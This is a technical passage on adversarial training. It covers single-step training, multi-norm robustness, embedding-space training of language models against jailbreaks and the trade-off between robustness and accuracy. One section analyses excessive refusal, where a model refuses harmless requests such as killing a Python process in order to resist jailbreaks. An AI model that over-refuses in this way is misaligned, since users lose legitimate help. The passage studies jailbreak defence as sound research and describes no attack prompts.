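The largest gain comes from single-step training against sparse attacks, where catastrophic overfitting had left Zhong and colleagues with 0.0% robust accuracy. They tried two changes to the loss. One is a trade-off between the clean and robust losses,

$$(1-a)\,f(\theta;x)+a\,f_\epsilon(\theta;x).$$

If the clean loss is smooth, only the second term has kinks, so the largest possible jump in the gradient shrinks by the factor a. The other method uses soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over the wrong classes. Zhong and colleagues prove that soft labels lower their bound on the loss's Lipschitz constant but do not change the bound on its smoothness.

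They then trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack and tested them against the same 20-pixel attacks as before. Self-adaptive training takes its soft labels from a moving average of the network's past predictions. TRADES combines both ideas, using the network's prediction on the clean image as the soft label for the perturbed image.

| Robust accuracy after one-step training | Alone | With self-adaptive training | With self-adaptive training and input noise |
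|---|---|---|---|
| Robust loss | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, also used in the attack | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The best combination reaches 63.0%, above the 61.7% from TRADES with a 20-step attack. With self-adaptive training and noise, the 20-step version reaches 65.5%, but it takes 5 hours and 22 minutes to train instead of 50 minutes.

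These figures don't fit the smoothness explanation well. The trade-off loss, which in theory should shrink the jumps, gives only 2.6% accuracy on its own and still suffers catastrophic overfitting. Soft labels, which in theory leave the smoothness bound unchanged, raise accuracy to 29.3% and prevent the overfitting. Using the TRADES loss in the attack as well adds 24 points to plain TRADES, a gain that Zhong and colleagues attribute to better adversarial examples.

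Other evidence from the same experiments does link instability to the collapse. A 20-step attack that stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image keeps the parameter gradients moderate, and training succeeds. Without this stopping rule, the gradients grow large and the network collapses even with 20 steps. But the rule also weakens the attack, and large gradients indicate a steep loss, which need not have kinks.

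### Smoothness or regularisation

Weight averaging, flat minima and soft labels also help ordinary networks, where no adversary creates kinks in the loss. A fair test would apply each method to clean training too, and count only the additional gain under adversarial training as possible evidence that smoothing the loss helps. It would also rerun the attack at nearby parameters to measure the jumps in the gradient directly.

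Kanai and colleagues came closest to checking the mechanism. They plotted the robust loss around their trained networks and found that EntropySGD had not necessarily flattened it, though the training loss was lower than with the other methods. They couldn't plot the smoothed objective S because evaluating S for a deep network takes too much computation.

They also combined EntropySGD with TRADES and AWP on a WideResNet-34-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.6% without EntropySGD, 55.8% with it, and 56.3% when they switched back to stochastic gradient descent after epoch 150. They concluded that non-smoothness matters most early in training, when the step size is large. This is plausible because a large step is more likely to cross a kink, but the run with the switch also used a different averaging weight, so the half-point gain may not come from the switch.

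## Several norms at once, and norm balls inside language models

So far the adversary has had one norm and one radius, but real attackers can choose others, and a network trained on one ball is often weak on the rest. In their paper on adaptive step sizes, Xiao and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network on one norm and tested it on all three, with radii of 12 for $\ell_1$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 0.03 for $\ell_\infty$ (just under 8/255). Croce and Hein (2021) made the same comparison with stronger attacks in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*.

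| Robust accuracy, Xiao and colleagues / Croce and Hein | $\ell_1$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on $\ell_1$ | 89.84% / 59.5% | 0.00% / 64.9% | 0.00% / 22.1% |
| Trained on $\ell_2$ | 41.41% / 25.3% | 61.72% / 68.7% | 39.84% / 27.3% |
| Trained on $\ell_\infty$ | 17.19% / 6.3% | 53.91% / 59.7% | 46.88% / 48.1% |

Both studies find that $\ell_\infty$ training gives decent protection against $\ell_2$ attacks and little against $\ell_1$. The 17.19% is only 22 of the 128 test images that Xiao and colleagues used for this comparison, and the stronger attack leaves a similar network with 6.3% accuracy.

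The 89.84% figure almost certainly overstates the network's robustness. The $\ell_1$ ball of radius 12 contains the whole $\ell_2$ ball of radius $12/\sqrt{3072}\approx0.217$, so a network with that accuracy would have to keep at least 89.84% at $\ell_2$ radius 0.217 and then fall to zero by radius 0.5. A similar network in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, had 69.1% accuracy under the $\ell_1$ PGD attack it was trained on, but 7.9% once they added attacks that use no gradients. Xiao and colleagues use the same kind of $\ell_1$ attack and note that it stops finding adversarial examples late in training. About 60% is a more realistic figure for a network of this size.

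Weakness on other norms is common among published models too. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that their accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the worst norm than under $\ell_\infty$ alone.

### Why the norms compete

In a linear model, the $\ell_\infty$ adversary lowers the margin by $\epsilon_\infty\sum_j|\theta_j|$ and the $\ell_1$ adversary lowers it by $\epsilon_1\max_j|\theta_j|$. Training against the $\ell_\infty$ adversary therefore favours relying on a few strong features, while training against the $\ell_1$ adversary favours many small weights.

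Suppose an input with label +1 has 10 strong features of value 0.5 and 1,000 weak ones of value 0.02, and the adversary can use any perturbation in the full norm balls. One model puts a weight of 0.2 on each strong feature, and another puts 0.05 on each weak feature. Both have a clean margin of 1.

| Model | Worst margin, $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 | Worst margin, $\ell_1$ radius 12 |
|---|---|---|
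| Strong features only | 0.94 | −1.40 |
| Weak features only | −0.57 | 0.40 |
| 40% of the first plus 60% of the second | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The mixture is only barely robust to both adversaries, and no mixture of these two models can do much better.

### Worst-case and average losses

Write $f_p(\theta)$ for the robust loss under the $\ell_p$ ball with its own radius $\epsilon_p$. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train on several balls:

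$$f_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\max_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}f_p(\theta),\qquad f_{\text{avg}}(\theta)=\frac13\sum_{p\in\{1,2,\infty\}}f_p(\theta).$$

The worst-case loss is an ordinary robust loss whose perturbation set is the union of the three balls. It corresponds to union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. The average loss is appropriate when the attacker picks a norm at random.

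MAX, the direct method for the worst-case loss, runs separate $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues instead proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs a single attack. At each step, it computes one move per norm from the current perturbation, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. For the average loss, AVG trains on all three perturbations, and stochastic adversarial training (SAT) draws one norm at random for each batch.

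Croce and Hein compared these methods and their own method, E-AT, on a ResNet-18. The times come from fine-tuning runs, in which ordinary $\ell_\infty$ training took 151 seconds per epoch.

| Method | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
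| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

The worst-case methods gain about four points of union accuracy over the average ones and lose about three points of clean accuracy. Maini and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for MSD, with 47.0% union accuracy against 34.9% for MAX and 40.6% for AVG. They also found MAX and AVG hard to tune. With Croce and Hein's stronger attacks, MAX roughly matches MSD, so much of MSD's earlier advantage probably came from the weaker attacks used to train MAX.

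### Kinks and constants of the combined losses

Xiao and colleagues state that in linear regression both combined losses have kinks wherever any single-norm loss does. This is right for the average loss. The single-norm losses are convex, so the slope can only jump upwards at a kink, and upward jumps cannot cancel when we add the losses.

The worst-case loss is different. At most parameter values one norm has the highest loss, and only its kinks matter there. But new kinks appear where two norms tie. For a linear model with the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ losses tie when

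$$\frac{\sum_j|\theta_j|}{\max_j|\theta_j|}=\frac{12}{8/255}=382.5.$$

Below this ratio the $\ell_1$ adversary does more damage, and a weight of zero no longer creates a kink. In the example, the ratio is 10 for the model with strong features, 1,000 for the one with weak features and 385 for the mixture. The best compromise is at a new kink, where lowering one loss raises the other.

Both combined losses keep the single-norm Lipschitz constant $L_\theta$ and remain weakly convex with constant $L_{\theta\theta}$. For the fixed amount η by which the gradient can jump, Xiao and colleagues take the average of the single-norm values for the average loss and the largest value for the worst-case loss. The largest value is enough even when the worst perturbation switches from one ball to another, because we can bound the change in two stages, from the first perturbation back to the clean image and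 from there to the second. If we measure $L_{\theta x}$ in the Euclidean norm and use the largest $\ell_2$ lengths on CIFAR-10 (3.46, 0.5 and 1.74), η is at most $3.8L_{\theta x}$ for the average loss and $6.9L_{\theta x}$ for the worst-case loss.

Their result for strongly concave inner problems fails for the worst-case loss. They state that the loss is smooth, with the smallest of the three concavity constants in the usual formula. That formula needs a convex perturbation set, and the union of the balls isn't convex. For a counterexample, take two input values and the loss

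$$f(\theta;\delta)=\theta\cdot\delta-\tfrac12\|\delta\|_2^2,$$

with $\ell_\infty$ radius 1 and $\ell_1$ radius 1.5. Each single-norm loss has a smoothness constant of at most 1. At θ = (3, 1.375), however, the perturbations (1, 1) and (1.5, 0) tie for the worst, with a loss of 3.375. The parameter gradient equals the worst perturbation, so it jumps from one to the other as the second weight crosses 1.375.

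### A step size for each norm

For the average loss, Xiao and colleagues use the differences in smoothness to take larger steps. If $f_p$ has smoothness constant $\beta_p$, they update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac13\sum_p\alpha_p\nabla f_p(\theta),\qquad\alpha_p\le\frac1{\beta_p}.$$

Suppose the three constants are 1, 1 and 10. The average loss then has a smoothness constant of at most 4, which allows a single step size of 0.25. Separate step sizes of 1, 1 and 0.1 average 0.7. For convex losses, the distance between two runs that take the same separate steps still never grows, so the stability bound holds with the average step size in place of α.

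But unequal step sizes minimise a different weighted sum of the losses, so the bound on the optimisation error gains a term that grows with the differences between the step sizes and doesn't shrink with longer training.

Nobody knows $\beta_p$ for a neural network, so the practical version uses

$$\alpha_p=\alpha\,\frac{f_{\text{avg}}(\theta)}{f_p(\theta)}.$$

The reasoning is that a loss with constant $\beta_p$ can exceed its minimum by at most $\beta_p/2$ times the squared distance to the minimiser, so a high loss suggests a large $\beta_p$. This gives only a lower bound on $\beta_p$, and a loss can also be high because the attack is strong. With losses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the multipliers are 2, 1 and 0.67, so the norm with the lowest loss gets the largest step. This is the opposite of how Xiao and colleagues describe the method, which is as adapting to the norms that the model has not yet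 learned well. Since $\nabla f_p/f_p$ is the gradient of $\log f_p$, the update is gradient descent on the sum of the logarithms, with a varying step size.

It still worked better than AVG in their experiments, which averaged five runs.

| | CIFAR-10, mean of three attacks | CIFAR-10, union | CIFAR-100, mean of three attacks | CIFAR-100, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 56.91% | 43.28% | 33.73% | 24.31% |
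| MSD | 57.49% | 46.99% | 34.02% | 26.21% |
| Separate step sizes | 59.16% | 46.05% | 35.39% | 25.29% |

The $\ell_1$ attack in these tests is the older, weaker one, so the accuracies are probably too high. The baseline results for the $\ell_\infty$-trained CIFAR-10 network also contain an error, since its union accuracy (40.11%) cannot exceed its $\ell_1$ accuracy (17.19%) on the same images. All the methods in the table used weight averaging, which alone added 1.6 to 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, about as much as the separate step sizes did.

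### Training on the two extreme norms

Croce and Hein asked whether training needs all three norms. For a linear model with the usual radii, the answer is no. The squared $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is at most the largest absolute weight times the sum of the absolute weights, so

$$\max\Big(\epsilon_1\max_j|\theta_j|,\;\epsilon_\infty\sum_j|\theta_j|\Big)\ge\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}\,\|\theta\|_2.$$

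For CIFAR-10 the square root is about 0.614, so an $\ell_2$ adversary of radius 0.5 never does more damage than the stronger of the other two. Geometrically, a linear classifier that is robust on two balls is also robust on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Croce and Hein give 0.618 as the exact radius of the largest $\ell_2$ ball inside this hull.

A neural network has no such guarantee outside the union itself, which contains an $\ell_2$ ball of radius only about 0.219. Croce and Hein tested which radius better describes real networks by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 with several pairs of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ radii that had the same product, from 16/255 and 6 to 4/255 and 24. The $\ell_2$ radius that the union guarantees ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, but the networks had similar $\ell_2$ robustness, as expected from the linear argument.

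Their method, extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT), therefore attacks each batch with either $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$. During fine-tuning it more often picks the norm with the higher recent error, the reverse of the weighting that Xiao and colleagues use. Three epochs of this fine-tuning raised the union accuracy of a large $\ell_\infty$-trained network from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%.

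Training on two norms is no longer enough when the $\ell_2$ ball extends beyond the convex hull. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) raised the $\ell_2$ radius to 1.5, and E-AT's union accuracy fell to 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX and 37.1% for RAMP's own method. RAMP trains on the worse of two attacks and, for images that the network still classifies correctly under the first, pulls the prediction under the second towards the prediction under the first. It also mixes in the parts of ordinary training updates that point in a similar direction to the adversarial ones. At the usual radii, its union accuracy on a ResNet-18 was 44.6%, against 44.0% for MAX, a difference within the variation between runs. On the largest fine-tuned network, it reached 53.3%, 1.7 points above E-AT.

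Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly builds on these methods. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) still trains on $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations, with one norm per batch. *S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty based on second-order statistics of the weights, and reports the best union accuracy at two sets of radii on CIFAR-10.

In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) vary some of the network's weights by input instead of using one set for every norm. They start with an $\ell_1$-trained and an $\ell_\infty$-trained network and train a curve of networks between them in parameter space. Networks near each end do best on that end's norm, while $\ell_2$ robustness peaks in between. They then take the most influential layers from several points on the curve and add small routing networks that choose one version of each layer for each input. An attacker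 can try to make the routing networks choose a weak version, so Zhang and Wang exclude points on the curve with poor worst-case robustness. Union accuracy rose by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 on ImageNet-100 over the best competing method.

Union accuracy figures aren't always comparable across papers, because definitions of the term vary. *Generalist++* (2025) uses it for the average of the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ accuracies. A model with accuracies of 50% and 70% would score 60% by that definition, though its true union accuracy can't exceed 50%.

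### A ball around the words

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nobody can change a token by 8/255. The model's first step, however, is to replace each token with a list of numbers called its embedding, and an adversary in training can perturb those. If the prompt has embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, one natural perturbation set is

$$\|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\quad\text{for every token }i,$$

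where the model reads $e_i+\delta_i$ in place of $e_i$. The inner step is PGD again, applied to the embeddings. This takes far less computation than searching through possible replacements for the tokens themselves.

The radius of a norm ball in embedding space has no natural scale. If we multiply every embedding by 10 and rescale the rest of the network to compensate, the model's outputs stay the same, but a ball of radius 0.1 allows only a tenth as much relative change. If the embeddings are trainable, training could even lower the robust loss by making them longer, without making the model any harder to fool with real text. Setting the radius as a fraction of the typical embedding length, or freezing the embeddings, prevents this.

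Researchers use this kind of training mainly against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The inner problem is to find a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely, and the outer problem is to train the model to refuse anyway. In 2024 Xhonneux and colleagues introduced two such methods, CAT and CAPO. CAT also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful, and CAPO adapts a method for learning from preferences between answers. Both methods made five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to attacks on actual text, while largely preserving their usefulness.

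Latent adversarial training perturbs a network's hidden activations, the numbers that pass between layers, within a norm ball. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that it usually improved both robustness to unfamiliar attacks and performance on clean data, compared with perturbing the inputs. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues aimed the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours, and their method outperformed a strong defence trained on text attacks with far less computation.

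It isn't obvious why training on these perturbations should help against real prompts. A small ball around an embedding may contain no other token's embedding, and no $\delta_i$ can change a prompt's length, as an attacker does by adding words. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a partial answer for linear transformers, a simplified kind of language model, that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. They prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original input, and the bound falls as the training radius in embedding space grows.

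The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches different directions. If the largest is σ, an input change of length r moves the embedding by at most σr, so a ball of radius ε in embedding space covers every input change up to length ε/σ. This connects embedding changes to input changes fairly directly in linear regression, where inputs are numbers. For text the connection remains an analogy, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount.

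Some methods therefore bring real text back into training. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT (2025) combines embedding perturbations with some token attacks and takes about as long as CAT and CAPO. The same paper describes a 2025 result by Fu and colleagues that training against added text of one length can protect against added text of quadratically greater length.

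### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request is perfectly robust to jailbreaks, just as a linear model with θ = 0 is robust because no perturbation can change its output. Only the loss on harmless requests in the training data discourages this solution, and a larger perturbation radius makes it harder to answer those requests while still resisting jailbreaks.

Suppose the questions "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have the same number of tokens. If the embeddings of the harmless question lie inside the balls around those of the harmful one, a model that refuses throughout those balls must refuse the harmless question too. This conflict starts when the radius reaches the full distance between the two questions, rather than half the distance as with two classes of images, because only the harmful question has balls around it. The radius should be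 large enough to cover an attacker's changes but small enough to exclude nearby harmless questions, and there may be no value that does both.

Fu and Wang add a regularisation term inspired by their theory, and in their experiments on real language models it improved the trade-off between resistance to jailbreaks and usefulness. This suggests that existing training loses more usefulness than it has to, although the conflict between neighbouring requests remains.

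### What carries over from images

Much of the earlier smoothness theory applies to embeddings with little change. The proof that the gradient jumps by at most $2\epsilon L_{\theta x}$ assumes only a fixed ball of perturbations and a clean loss with finite constants, so it holds whether δ changes a pixel, an embedding or a hidden activation. Many language models use smooth activation functions, so the assumption of a finite $L_{\theta\theta}$ on a bounded region suits them better than it suits ReLU image networks. On such a region, their robust loss is also weakly convex.

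The length of the prompt takes over the part that the number of pixels played. If each of n tokens can move by ε, the whole perturbation can have a Euclidean length of $\epsilon\sqrt n$, and the bound on the jump becomes

$$2\epsilon\sqrt n\,L_{\theta x}.$$

For a prompt of 400 tokens, the extra factor is 20.

If training keeps the radius at a fixed fraction of the current embedding length and also updates the embeddings, the ball changes with θ. Differentiating the loss with δ held fixed then misses part of the gradient, because the worst perturbation gets longer as the embeddings do. The robust loss is also no longer guaranteed to have Lipschitz constant at most $L_\theta$. If the loss changes by at most $L_x$ per unit of perturbation length, and the length limit for the whole prompt changes by at most r per unit change in θ, the constant can rise to $L_\theta+rL_x$. Fixing the radius before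 training starts avoids both problems.

The language-model results above measure resistance to attacks and usefulness, but not jumps in the gradient. They don't show how large the jumps are in practice, whether gradually increasing the radius or averaging the weights would help, or whether kinks contribute to excessive refusals. The jumps could be measured with the earlier test for kinks, which reruns the attack at nearby parameters. Comparing training runs with equally strong attacks but different jump sizes could then show whether smoothness affects refusals.

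## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Making a model more robust to attacks can make it worse on ordinary inputs. A language model trained to resist jailbreaks, for example, may also refuse harmless questions. Researchers first measured this trade-off in image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, about eight percentage points less than an ordinary network. Theorists have attributed this loss to the data, too few training examples, overly simple models and the training method. Much of their disagreement comes from their different assumptions.

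### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a two-class problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are only weakly correlated with y. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

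With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses this average has 99.87% clean accuracy, compared with 95% for one that uses only the reliable feature.

An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can shift every weak feature by ε towards the wrong label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to (0.03 − ε)y.

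| $\ell_\infty$ radius | Accuracy using the weak features | Accuracy using the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At ε = 2η = 0.06, the attacked weak features have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. The reliable feature is ±1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict, however it combines the features. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the radius is at least 2η, its robust accuracy is at most

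$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19δ here. To see why, consider an example with label +1 whose reliable feature is right. After the attack, it looks just like a clean example with label −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier can't get both right, and the attacked kind is 19 times as common, because the reliable feature is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. Above 95%, each extra point of clean accuracy therefore lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points. At 99% clean accuracy, the ceiling is 19%.

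More data doesn't help, since the ceiling applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. The training loss does matter. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least $4/\sqrt d$), a support vector machine trained on the clean loss has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. When it is trained on the robust loss, both accuracies are 95%.

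An accurate and robust classifier is impossible by construction in this distribution, and the theorem doesn't show that photographs resemble it. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people seem to be both accurate and robust, but reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore. They also found the predicted pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training on only the more predictive pixels produced a fairly robust classifier.

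### A dial between the two errors

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits the robust error into the clean error and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. This identity doesn't imply a trade-off, because both parts can be zero. The paper's example of a trade-off divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the pieces makes no clean errors, but its robust error is 100% because the adversary can always reach a neighbouring piece. A classifier that always predicts the same label has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

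Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. Write π(x) for the probabilities that the model assigns to the classes and D for a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. TRADES minimises the average of

$$f(\theta;x,y)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}D\big(\pi(x),\pi(x+\delta)\big).$$

The second term doesn't involve the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. Its attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image, because at δ = 0 the difference and its gradient are both zero.

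Raising 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the model becomes more robust, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST at radius 0.1, where the task is easier, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raises robust accuracy by 4.6. These figures are for one training method on a fixed amount of data, and a better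 method or more data could improve both accuracies.

### Noise in linear regression

For linear regression, we can calculate the best possible trade-off exactly. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, assume that the inputs are independent standard normal variables and that the target is θ₀·x plus noise with variance σ². The errors of a model θ are then normally distributed with variance

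$$s^2=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,$$

which is also the model's average clean loss. An $\ell_2$ adversary of radius ε adds ε‖θ‖₂ to the size of every error. The average robust loss is therefore

$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\epsilon\|\theta\|_2\,s+\epsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2.$$

The best models are all shrunken copies aθ₀ of the true one. With ‖θ₀‖₂ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Shrinkage factor a | Clean loss | Robust loss |
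|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true model) | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true model has the lowest clean loss, and a model whose parameter vector is about half as long has the lowest robust loss. The trade-off curve between the two losses is a limit that no amount of data can improve on.

Without noise, the formula implies that the true model also minimizes the robust loss at every radius up to $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so there is no trade-off in that range. With noise, even the true model makes errors, and the adversary enlarges each by ε‖θ‖₂. Shrinking the true model's parameters slightly then lowers the robust loss in proportion to the shrinkage, but raises the clean loss only in proportion to the square of the shrinkage.

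Javanmard and colleagues also analyze adversarial training with limited data. When there are fewer training examples than weights, it lowers the clean loss compared with ordinary training. With many more examples than weights, it raises the clean loss, and its results approach the curve for unlimited data.

### Too few examples

In that regression problem, perturbing the input changes the true value θ₀·x, but the model must still predict the original value. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that small changes to a photograph are different because they leave the right answer unchanged. They therefore assume that perturbations never change the right answer and that the true model has no error. Even under these assumptions, adversarial training can raise the clean error if there are too few training examples.

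A small version of their example has three weights, with true values (1, 0, 1) and no noise. The only training input is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many models fit it perfectly, and the one with the smallest l_2 norm is (0, 0, 1). Adding a second input, (1, 1, 0), with target 1 changes the smallest-norm fit to (0.5, 0.5, 1). This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further away. If the second input feature varies much more than the first, the clean error rises. With variances of 1 and 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75, even though the added example is correct. A third example that determines the second weight would remove the error.

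Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples near the training images. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows.

This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when data is scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduces it when data is plentiful. Both findings can be right if the drop in clean accuracy first grows and then shrinks as data is added. Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that this happens in a simple model with a weak adversary, but that with an adversary strong enough to change the right answer, the drop remains however much data there is.

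Raghunathan and colleagues recommend robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs and a second model then trains robustly on all the data. They prove that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the second model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's. The proof considers all models that fit the labelled data and whose predictions no allowed perturbation can change. These models form a convex set that contains the true model. Robust self-training projects the ordinary model onto this set by picking the model whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's. Projection never increases distances, as the discussion of PGD showed, so the new model is at least as close to the true one as the ordinary model was. The squared distance here is the clean error. The new model's robust error equals its clean error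 because allowed perturbations don't change its predictions.

On CIFAR-10, they used 500,000 unlabelled images and a WideResNet-28-10, and attacked with 20-step PGD at $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
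| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust networks trained with PGD were 7.9 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks trained on the same data. When both had the extra images, the gap fell to 4.6 points. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of the gap. The remaining 4.6 points might disappear with still more images, or they might have another cause.

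### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether the classes in real image collections are close enough for an adversary to confuse them. If any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is accurate and robust at every radius below r. An attack that moves an image by less than r leaves it closer to its own class than to any other.

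They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels.

| Dataset | Twice the attack radius | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues found that every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation radius, after leaving out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes). They conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification. They add that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution aren't separated, because normal distributions overlap everywhere.

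The measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because in high dimensions almost any finite sample is well separated. If we draw 60,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with the numbers used above, it is practically certain that every pair will differ by more than 3 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, which is 25 times the separation the argument requires at radius 0.06. The sample would easily pass the test, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the images collected so far represent all the images that could occur.

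Their training experiments are better evidence against attributing the trade-off to an inflexible model. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.5% of clean test images and 43.5% of attacked ones. The network was therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but had difficulty generalising to new ones, as in robust overfitting.

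Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Clean accuracy was still 2.6 points below the 96.7% reached by ordinary training with dropout.

### How the cost depends on the norm and the radius

The conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' example depends on the $\ell_\infty$ norm. An adversary with an $\ell_2$ radius r can shift the average of the 10,000 weak features by at most r/100, which it does by spreading the perturbation evenly over them. At r = 0.99, the average still has a mean of about 0.02, or two standard deviations, and the classifier that uses it keeps 97.8% accuracy. Once r reaches 1, the adversary can cancel the reliable feature. The classifier that uses the weak features is therefore more robust at every $\ell_2$ radius than the one that uses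 the reliable feature, as well as more accurate. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary is stronger here because it can change every feature by the full radius at once.

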